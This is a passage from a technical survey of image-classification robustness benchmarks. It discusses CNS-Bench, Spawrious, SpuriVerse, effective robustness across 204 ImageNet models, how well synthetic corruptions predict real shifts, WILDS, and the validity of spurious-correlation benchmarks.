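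CNS-Bench keeps 192,168 of 420,000 generated pictures. It keeps a picture only if its versions at all six strengths pass the filter, so the same subjects appear at every strength. In a final check of 300 pictures, people rejected three, or 1%. Because the sample is small, the true rate could be nearly 3%, and it may be higher at the strongest settings.

### Rankings that change with the strength of the shift

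The supplement to *CNS-Bench* lists accuracy at each strength, averaged over the 14 shifts. Here are three of the models, in percent:

| Model | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | Average of six strengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 93 | 92 | 89 | 85 | 79 | 89 |
| ResNet-50 | 91 | 89 | 85 | 80 | 72 | 85 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 87 | 88 | 87 | 86 | 81 | 86 |

CLIP comes last at strength 1 but first at strength 2.5, where it is 9 points ahead of ResNet-50. A benchmark with a single severity would show only one of these rankings. Averaging across strengths also hides the change, because ConvNeXt has the best average even though CLIP is more accurate at the two highest strengths. ConvNeXt would be the better choice for someone who expects mild changes, and CLIP for someone who expects severe ones.

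The ranking of models can also change as a single shift gets stronger. With the painting-style shift, a standard vision transformer did better than the other designs at low strengths and worse at high ones. Dünkel and colleagues found similar changes when they applied seven levels of the ImageNet-C contrast corruption, so the effect isn't specific to generated images.

They also record each picture's failure point, the lowest strength at which a model gets it wrong:

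failure point = min { s : f(X(s)) ≠ c }

X(s) is the picture at strength s, f is the model and c is the correct class. Failures build up gradually as snow gets stronger, but many models fail abruptly when the cartoon style reaches a strength of around 1.5. This may be because they start to predict "comic book", an ImageNet class that arguably fits a cartoon fox.

The strengths are only a rough scale. People who looked at samples could clearly identify the intended shift in 24% of pictures at strength 1 and 84% at strength 2.5. A small drop at strength 1 may therefore mean only that most of the pictures had hardly changed.

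### Spawrious

Diffusion models can also generate a whole training set. *Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) uses 152,064 generated pictures of four dog breeds (bulldog, dachshund, labrador and corgi) in six settings (desert, jungle, dirt, snow, beach and mountain). The prompts also vary the dog's coat, its pose and the time of day. Every breed has the same number of pictures.

The benchmark links breeds to backgrounds in two ways. In the one-to-one version, each breed appears on its own background in 97% of its pictures in one training environment and 87% in the other. The remaining pictures show a background that all four breeds share. At test time, every breed appears on a background that was paired with another breed in training.

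In the many-to-many version, pairs of breeds share pairs of backgrounds. For example, in the training images, bulldogs and dachshunds appear only on beaches and snow, while labradors and corgis appear only on mountains and in deserts. The background narrows the answer to two breeds, so a model also has to use the dog's appearance to tell them apart. The test images swap the two pairs of backgrounds, so the background always suggests the wrong pair of breeds.

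The table shows some of the original results for a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, in percent. CORAL is a training method that makes the average and covariance of a network's features similar across environments.

| Method | One-to-one, hard | Many-to-many, medium | Many-to-many, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 71.3 | 53.1 | 58.7 |
| Group DRO | 77.0 | 61.0 | 60.9 |
| IRM | 74.9 | 67.8 | 60.9 |
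| CORAL | 79.7 | 65.2 | 68.0 |

Lynch and colleagues set the difficulty levels by how well ERM did on different combinations, which is a mild form of failure-based selection. The levels do not always hold for another network. With a ResNet-18, ERM scored lower on the hard many-to-many version (47.0%) than on the medium one (51.4%), but with a ResNet-50 it scored higher on the hard version.

To limit wrong labels, they ran a captioning model on every picture and kept only those whose caption included keywords such as "dog". This check can't detect a labrador drawn in place of a corgi. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) reports that a segmentation model failed to find a dog in fewer than 0.1% of the pictures, mostly because the dog was tiny. This outside check can't detect a wrong breed either.

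The models' accuracy of 98% to 99% on new pictures with the training backgrounds is better evidence about the breeds. Random mix-ups between breeds must therefore be rare, at least on those backgrounds. But if the generator consistently drew corgis with the wrong ears, the models would learn the wrong ears and still score well.

Spawrious images also don't have separate layers for the dog and the background, so *Inference Dynamics* had to use other vision models to find and cut out each dog before swapping backgrounds. Waterbirds and UrbanCars don't need this step.

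### SpuriVerse

In Spawrious, the researchers choose the misleading cue. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, instead looked for cues that already mislead vision-language models, then used generated images to test each suspicion. They ran GPT-4o on 55,911 multiple-choice questions about pictures and narrowed down its errors:

1. GPT-4o answered 11,225 questions wrongly.
2. Asked whether a misleading cue could explain each error, it accepted 1,717 and suggested the cue.
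3. Human annotators agreed on 194 of these and corrected the suggested cues where necessary.
4. For each of the 194, Stable Diffusion made ten images with the cue and ten without it. The correct answer was the same for all 20.
5. The researchers kept 124 cues for which at least one of three models was at least 30 percentage points less accurate on the images with the cue.

In one example, a model labels an image of a person holding an umbrella on a sunny day as rainy. If it makes the same mistake on generated images of people with umbrellas in sunshine, but not on similar generated images without umbrellas, the umbrella is probably the cause. Both sets are generated, so an artificial look shouldn't by itself explain the difference.

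The final benchmark has 1,364 questions, made up of the 124 original pictures and ten generated images with the cue for each. Yang and colleagues tested 15 models, including these (accuracy in percent):

| Model | Original pictures | Generated images with the cue | Other questions from the same sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.3 | 47.0 | 82.7 |
| o3 | 29.0 | 50.0 | 85.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4 | 37.4 | 78.8 |
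| Qwen-VL-Max | 37.1 | 42.9 | 78.8 |
| Random guessing | 40.7 | 40.7 | 40.7 |

GPT-4o ties for last place on the original pictures but has the third-best score of the 15 models on the generated ones. The original pictures were selected from its errors, so its low score on them reflects the selection more than its ability. All the other models also did worse than guessing on the original pictures, which suggests that many of the cues mislead models in general, although disputed answers in the source questions could also contribute.

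The 30-point rule is a weak filter because each set has only ten images. If a cue has no effect and a model is right half the time on both sets, the model would still score at least 30 points lower on the images with the cue about 13% of the time. With three such models and independent errors, about a third of harmless cues would pass. The benchmark also reuses the images used to choose which cues to keep, so the scores on generated images are probably somewhat too low.

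People checked that the generated images matched their descriptions, and the researchers rewrote descriptions that the generator handled badly. Training on such images helped one small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, much as generated edits helped on UrbanCars. Its accuracy on original pictures with cues it had not trained on rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, but its overall performance fell by about 14%.

### Biases of the generator and the judges

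A generated image can show the right object and still be a poor test of a shift such as snow. If the generator has learned that snowy scenes usually contain certain colours or animals, adding snow also changes the colours or animals in the image. Dünkel and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore can't always attribute a failure to the intended shift.

Dünkel and colleagues compared their generated pictures with OOD-CV, a set of real photos that includes different kinds of weather. A ResNet-50 trained on OOD-CV's training photos scored about 95% on the generated weather up to strength 1.5. It scored 68% on the real weather photos, which was lower than its score on even the high-strength generated pictures. They think the real photos are harder because they also differ in image quality and object size. The generated weather may also leave the object clearer than a real storm would.

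Newer generators won't necessarily fix this. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on images from 13 generators released between 2022 and 2025, then tested them on real photos. When the prompts contained only class names, classifiers trained on the newer generators' images tended to do worse. Those images looked better and followed prompts more closely, but they were less varied and had less realistic textures. The study concerns training images, but a lack of variety would also leave gaps in a test set.

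The models that filter the images also introduce bias. *Foundation Model-oriented Robustness* (2023), which also evaluates classifiers on generated images, notes that its scores favour the models it uses as judges and recommends using several judges. CNS-Bench keeps images that CLIP and DINOv2 still match to the class, which may favour those two model families. Both lose relatively little accuracy on the benchmark, but it is unclear how much of that is due to the filter. ImageNet-D has the opposite bias because it keeps images that CLIP gets wrong.

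## Whether scores on altered images predict accuracy on new photographs

Most people who use a semi-synthetic benchmark want to know how a model will do on unedited photos. If a training method greatly reduces errors on ImageNet-C, they would like to assume it also helps with photos from a new camera or country. Researchers test this assumption by running many models on both kinds of image and checking whether those that do well on one kind also do well on the other.

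The largest early test was *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, by Taori, Dave and colleagues. They ran 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions, which produced about a billion predictions. The models included 78 with standard training and 86 that used a method meant to improve robustness. The altered images covered repainted photos, adversarial attacks and 38 corruptions. They also used seven tests of natural shifts, which are shifts between sets of unedited images. These tests included ImageNetV2 (new photos collected by repeating ImageNet's procedure), ObjectNet and video frames.

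### Effective robustness

A more accurate model usually does better on every test, so a high score on new photos may only reflect general accuracy. Taori and colleagues give the example of one model that scores 80% on the ordinary test and 75% on the shifted one, and another that scores 90% and 76%. The second model scores slightly higher on the shifted test, but its accuracy drops 14 points, compared with 5 for the first.

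They therefore measure effective robustness, the accuracy a model has on the new photos beyond what its ordinary accuracy predicts:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is accuracy on the ordinary test, acc₂ is accuracy on the new photos, and β is the accuracy on the new photos expected of a standard model with the same acc₁. They estimate β by fitting a straight line to the 78 standard models, after converting each accuracy to log-odds:

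logit β(x) = w · logit(x) + b, with logit(x) = ln( x / (1 − x) )

Suppose the fit gives w = 1 and b = −ln 2, so that the odds of a right answer halve on the new photos. A standard model with 75% accuracy has odds of 3 to 1. Its expected odds on the new photos are 1.5 to 1, or 60%. The table compares it with three invented methods, with accuracy in percent and robustness in percentage points:

| Model | Ordinary photos | New photos | Expected on new photos | Effective robustness | Relative robustness |
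|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75 | 60 | 60.0 | 0 | – |
| Method A | 80 | 67 | 66.7 | 0.3 | 7 |
| Method B | 75 | 65 | 60.0 | 5.0 | 5 |
| Method C | 60 | 55 | 42.9 | 12.1 | −5 |

Method A has the best score on new photos, but almost all of its gain comes from higher accuracy in general. Method C has the highest effective robustness but is a bad choice, because it gets more of the new photos wrong than the standard model does. Its relative robustness, shown in the last column, is therefore negative. Relative robustness is a model's accuracy on the new photos with the method minus its accuracy on them without it. A useful method should score above zero on both measures.

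Adversarial training resembles Method C in practice. On one of the video tests, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but the ResNet-50s among them had an average relative robustness of −8.5 points.

### Little transfer across 204 models

For standard models, ordinary accuracy predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly (r² = 1.00) and accuracy on ObjectNet nearly as well (r² = 0.95). Most robustness methods left a model's accuracy on these datasets close to what its ordinary accuracy predicted.

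Taori and colleagues then checked whether models with high effective robustness on altered images also had it on ImageNetV2. The correlation was 0.24 for corruptions, which accounts for only about 6% of the variation between models, and −0.05 for adversarial attacks. They reached similar conclusions for the other natural shifts.

On ImageNetV2, however, there is little effective robustness to predict, since even the notable exceptions among accurate models were only 1 or 2 points above the line. Most of them had far more training data. EfficientNet-L2, which used 300 million extra images, lost 7.5 points on ImageNetV2, whereas a standard model with the same accuracy would lose 8.6, so its effective robustness was 1.1. But extra data did not always help, as a ResNet-101 trained on the same 300 million images had an effective robustness of −0.23. Cutting ImageNet's own training set to as little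 as 1/32 of its size lowered accuracy but did not change effective robustness.

An average over many corruptions could hide a few useful ones. Scores on brightness and Gaussian blur tracked results on natural shifts more closely than scores on most other corruptions. But models trained with those two corruptions had no substantial effective robustness on sets such as ImageNetV2, so a corruption can apparently help identify good models without being useful for training them.

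### Real blurry photos

In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021) disputed the conclusion that gains on altered images don't carry over. They built a set called Real Blurry Images by searching Flickr for ImageNet class names plus the word "blurry", collecting 1,000 photos from 100 classes. Everything that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on this set: larger models, layers that relate distant parts of a picture, pretraining on more data, and varied data augmentation. The lowest error came from combining AugMix with their own DeepAugment, which distorts training photos by passing them through an image-processing network whose weights have been deliberately altered.

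Larger and pretrained models also tend to do better on sharp photos, so some of their gain on blurry ones would be expected anyway. That objection is weaker for augmentation, which can raise accuracy on unusual images while barely changing it on ordinary ones. The same paper shows this with ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes. It also tests models on shopfronts from Google Street View, which they sort by type of business after training on North American photos. These are error rates for a ResNet-50, in percent:

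| Training | Ordinary photos, same 200 classes | ImageNet-R | Shopfronts, North America | Shopfronts, France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7.9 | 63.9 | 27.2 | 56.7 |
| Speckle noise | 8.1 | 62.1 | 28.5 | 57.4 |
| Style transfer | 8.9 | 58.5 | 29.9 | 59.3 |
| AugMix | 7.1 | 58.9 | 26.6 | 55.4 |
| DeepAugment | 7.5 | 57.8 | 30.5 | 59.1 |

AugMix and DeepAugment together cut the error on ImageNet-R to 53.2% and left the error on ordinary photos almost unchanged. On photos of French shopfronts, no method helped much, and three of the four increased the error. No method closed the gap on clothing photos either, where the test changed the size, visibility or viewpoint of the garments.

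### Why both results can hold

Synthetic blur and real blur both remove fine detail, so a network that handles one well has a good chance of handling the other. French shopfronts differ from Mexican ones in architecture and design, and no corruption in ImageNet-C resembles that difference. Success on Real Blurry Images therefore supports the claim that scores on synthetic blur predict accuracy on real blur. The 204-model comparison is evidence against extending that claim to natural shifts in general.

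Results on renditions fall somewhere in between. Hendrycks and colleagues think augmentation helps on renditions because it disturbs texture, and paintings and toys also have unfamiliar textures. Taori and colleagues found a compatible result on ImageNet-R, where AugMix with DeepAugment had an effective robustness of 11.2 points. The two groups disagree mainly about how far to generalise from the measurements.

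A corruption can also share a name with a real condition and still be a poor match for it. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested models that label every pixel of a street scene. They applied the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions, at the middle severity, to one set of street photos and compared the models' scores with their scores on real photos taken in bad weather or at night:

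| Synthetic condition | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Synthetic frost predicted performance in real fog better than synthetic fog did, possibly because ImageNet-C's fog doesn't get thicker with distance. The brightness corruption makes a photo lighter, so it is an odd stand-in for night.

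From the average, Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that researchers don't need to collect photos of real conditions. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) repeats the argument as part of a larger benchmark. The figures don't support such a strong conclusion. They correlate raw scores without correcting for ordinary performance, as effective robustness does, so part of the 0.759 may only reflect that models that do well on ordinary images also do well on other images. The fog score would also be of little use to someone building a car for foggy roads.

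### Choosing corruptions that predict better

If a narrow match is the problem, a wider range of corruptions might help. In *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) looked for the best way to choose the corruptions. They started with 40 and measured how much each pair overlaps, meaning how much training a network on one protects it against the other.

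Suppose a standard network keeps 40% of its accuracy on blurred photos, a network trained on blur keeps 80%, and a network trained on noise keeps 60%. Noise training then gives half the benefit of blur training on blurred photos. If blur training gives 30% of the benefit of noise training on noisy photos, the overlap between blur and noise is the average of 0.5 and 0.3, which is 0.4.

Grouping corruptions with similar patterns of overlap gave six categories, which correspond roughly to spatial changes, blur, lighting, fine-grained damage, colour changes and a mixed remainder. Across 21 models, the accuracy losses from two corruptions had an average correlation of 0.67 when the corruptions were in the same category and 0.10 when they were in different ones.

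Laugros and colleagues then built thousands of random benchmarks and compared the models' accuracy losses on them with their losses on five natural sets (ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNetV2, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet). Each row of the table averages 1,000 benchmarks:

| Categories covered | Corruptions from each | Total corruptions | Average correlation with natural sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 0.668 |
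| 3 | 2 | 6 | 0.694 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 | 0.716 |
| 4 | 3 | 12 | 0.720 |
| 6 | 2 | 12 | 0.740 |
| 6 | 3 | 18 | 0.748 |

The table shows the effects of two of their three design parameters. Among benchmarks of the same size, those that cover more categories have a higher correlation. Adding corruptions from each category also raises it. The third parameter is balance between categories. When they kept 12 corruptions from all six categories but let some categories dominate, the correlation fell from 0.740 to as low as 0.680.

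One of the 18-corruption selections, named ImageNet-Syn2Nat, had an average correlation of 0.748, while neither ImageNet-C nor ImageNet-P exceeded 0.702. This improvement is small compared with the uncertainty, because a single correlation of about 0.7 across 21 models has a standard error of roughly 0.1. But every benchmark was tested on the same models, which makes the comparison somewhat more reliable.

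ImageNetV2 was an exception, with correlations above 0.85 for both older benchmarks and 0.794 for ImageNet-Syn2Nat. These correlations are much higher than the 0.24 that Taori and colleagues found on the same photos, but the two studies measure different things. Laugros and colleagues use the plain drop in accuracy. They consider their models' ordinary accuracies comparable, but the models range from a ResNet-18 to a very large ResNeXt, and ordinary accuracy almost fully determines the drop on ImageNetV2. Differences in ordinary accuracy could therefore explain much of the high correlation.

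### The case for collecting real shifts

Koh and colleagues concluded that researchers need benchmarks built from shifts that occur in practice. Six of the ten datasets in their benchmark, WILDS, consist of images, such as tissue slides from different hospitals and satellite photos from different regions. A dataset was included only if the shift lowered performance substantially, experts in the field helped make the task realistic, and the training data varied enough that a model could plausibly learn to handle the shift. One model that identifies land use from satellite photos is right 55.3% of the time in the Americas but only 32.8% in Africa. Koh and colleagues also cite a method that improved robustness on a standard vision dataset but consistently harmed it on satellite images.

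Because of the first condition, WILDS can't show how often real shifts reduce performance. Koh and colleagues left out several candidates that caused no appreciable drop, including object recognition in driving footage from new places.

The WILDS paper presents its datasets as a complement to altered images, which it agrees allow cleaner experiments. Natural sets have the same drawback as the wildlife-camera photos described earlier, which is that several things change at once. The accuracy gap between Africa and the Americas could come from different buildings, different image quality or too few African training photos. The cause of the accuracy drop is disputed even for ImageNetV2, which was meant to copy ImageNet. Models lose 11% to 14% on it, but Hendrycks and colleagues cite a later analysis that traced most of this to a statistical bias in how the photos were selected and put the corrected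 drop at 3.6%.

Sorting real photos by their metadata can recover some experimental control. The Street View test varies camera, year and country one at a time. A standard ResNet-50's error rose from 27.2% to 28.6% with an older camera, to at most 28.3% with photos from earlier years, and to 56.7% with photos from France. Changing the country clearly raised the error far more than changing the camera or year, although "country" still combines many differences.

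Pooling varied photos can also hide failures. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched widely used natural benchmarks and found groups of related images where the close link between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on new photos, often called "accuracy on the line", breaks down. A close link across the pooled photos therefore doesn't show that misleading cues do little harm in practice. Because the researchers looked for such groups, their results are better evidence that the failures exist than of how common they are.

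In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that most popular benchmarks can't test reliance on misleading cues. Suppose 95% of cows stand on grass in training and 80% do in the new photos, with camels on sand in the same proportions. A model that uses the ground as a clue still scores higher on the new photos. A proper test needs a shift that makes the cue harmful, and then higher accuracy on images like the training set should no longer reliably mean higher accuracy on the new data. Salaudeen and colleagues suggest looking for natural events that break a correlation, such as a pandemic. Waterbirds and Colored MNIST break correlations by design.

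### Do benchmarks for misleading cues agree?

Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) found in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* that benchmarks meant to test the same ability often favour different training methods. In published results for 22 methods, worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds and CelebA were only mildly correlated. Accuracies on Waterbirds and NICO++, a set of photos of objects in varied settings, were negatively correlated. Last-layer retraining (DFR) was the best method on Waterbirds and the second-worst on NICO++. Scores varied about as much on Waterbirds as on NICO++, so the disagreement doesn't come from methods bunching near the top of the scale.

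Bell and colleagues propose three criteria for a valid benchmark:

- ERM failure: a model with standard training should do much worse on some groups than on others.
- Discriminative power: different methods should get different worst-group scores.
- Convergent validity: the benchmark should agree most with benchmarks that pose a similar problem.

The last criterion needs a measure of similarity. They train one model with ERM and another that gives small groups more weight, then compare how well each predicts the labels of the worst group:

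K = log [ P(labels | reweighted model) / P(labels | ERM model) ]

A high K means that the misleading cue accounts for much of the task's difficulty. The next step is to check whether each benchmark's agreement with other benchmarks falls as the difference in K grows. The final column below shows how steeply it falls, so higher is better. The middle columns show standard deviations in percentage points.

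| Benchmark | K | Spread across groups under ERM | Spread across methods | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
| Colored MNIST | 0.80 | 35.68 | 22.45 | 0.24 |
| ImageNet-9 | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |

ImageNet-9 fails all three criteria as a benchmark for ranking methods by worst-group accuracy. This is little evidence about the background gap, a measure designed for a different purpose. Waterbirds does best on convergent validity, possibly in part because one of the comparison sets was Citybirds, a version of Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds.

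NICO++ has a K of −0.47, so misleading cues don't seem to be its main difficulty. This makes its disagreement with Waterbirds less surprising, for much the same reason that blur scores don't predict accuracy on French shopfronts. But rankings can also change on a single benchmark. In Bell and colleagues' own runs, the best method on Waterbirds was LISA, which mixes pairs of training images, rather than DFR.

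For someone with a new dataset, they recommend calculating its K and using the method that did best on the valid benchmark with the nearest K. In a trial on eight datasets, this gave the best or equal-best result on five. The gains were often tiny. On Dollar Street, which shows household objects from around the world, accuracy in the worst region was 59.25%, compared with 58.65% for the method with the best average over all benchmarks. On another dataset, the recommended choice gave 72.31%, while the method with the best average over the valid benchmarks would have given 80.00%. Calculating K also requires group labels, which many real datasets lack.

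### Web-trained and vision-language models

Effective robustness assumes that the ordinary test resembles the training data. This is true for a model trained on ImageNet but not for one trained on LAION, whose ImageNet score may understate its accuracy on images like those it was trained on. If so, the accuracy expected on new photographs is too low, and the model looks more robust than it is.

Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, showed that this can reverse a conclusion. They compared models trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photos. With ImageNet as the ordinary test, the YFCC models generally looked more robust on ImageNetV2. With a test set drawn from YFCC, the ImageNet models did. Their remedy is to predict accuracy on new photos from both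 ordinary tests:

logit β(x, y) = w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + b

Here x and y are the accuracies on the two tests. For 14 CLIP models trained on part of LAION, average effective robustness over four natural sets was 5.96 points when the prediction used ImageNet accuracy alone and 0.00 when it used both accuracies. On ImageNet-R, using both reduced the typical prediction error from 9.23 points to 1.32. Some larger CLIP models that Shi and colleagues downloaded still had an advantage of about 7 points on ImageNet-R, compared with an apparent 40 points when the prediction used ImageNet alone.

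CLIP's apparent robustness therefore seems to come largely from what was in its training data, which fits the earlier results from *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* on renditions. Researchers can correct for this on both tests only when they know the training data, which rules out many commercial models.

This supports the 2020 advice to correct for ordinary accuracy, but doesn't show whether corruption scores predict natural robustness in web-trained models. Recent evidence is mostly indirect. *Bridging CLIP with DINO* (2026) adapts CLIP to test images as they arrive. It beats the strongest earlier method by 0.7 to 1.7 points on four natural image sets and also does well on corrupted images. *CLIP-RD* (2026), which trains a small CLIP model to imitate a larger one, also improves on an earlier method on both kinds of test. These two results are weak evidence of a general link,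 because a model that was only more accurate overall would show the same pattern.

*Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a study of chatbots that accept pictures, which tested 14 corruptions on seven benchmarks and found only a weak correlation between accuracy and robustness. A corruption test may therefore provide information that ordinary accuracy doesn't, but this result doesn't show whether that information helps predict accuracy on new photographs. Testing that would also require correcting for language priors, which could make scores on corrupted images and new photographs agree for reasons unrelated to vision.
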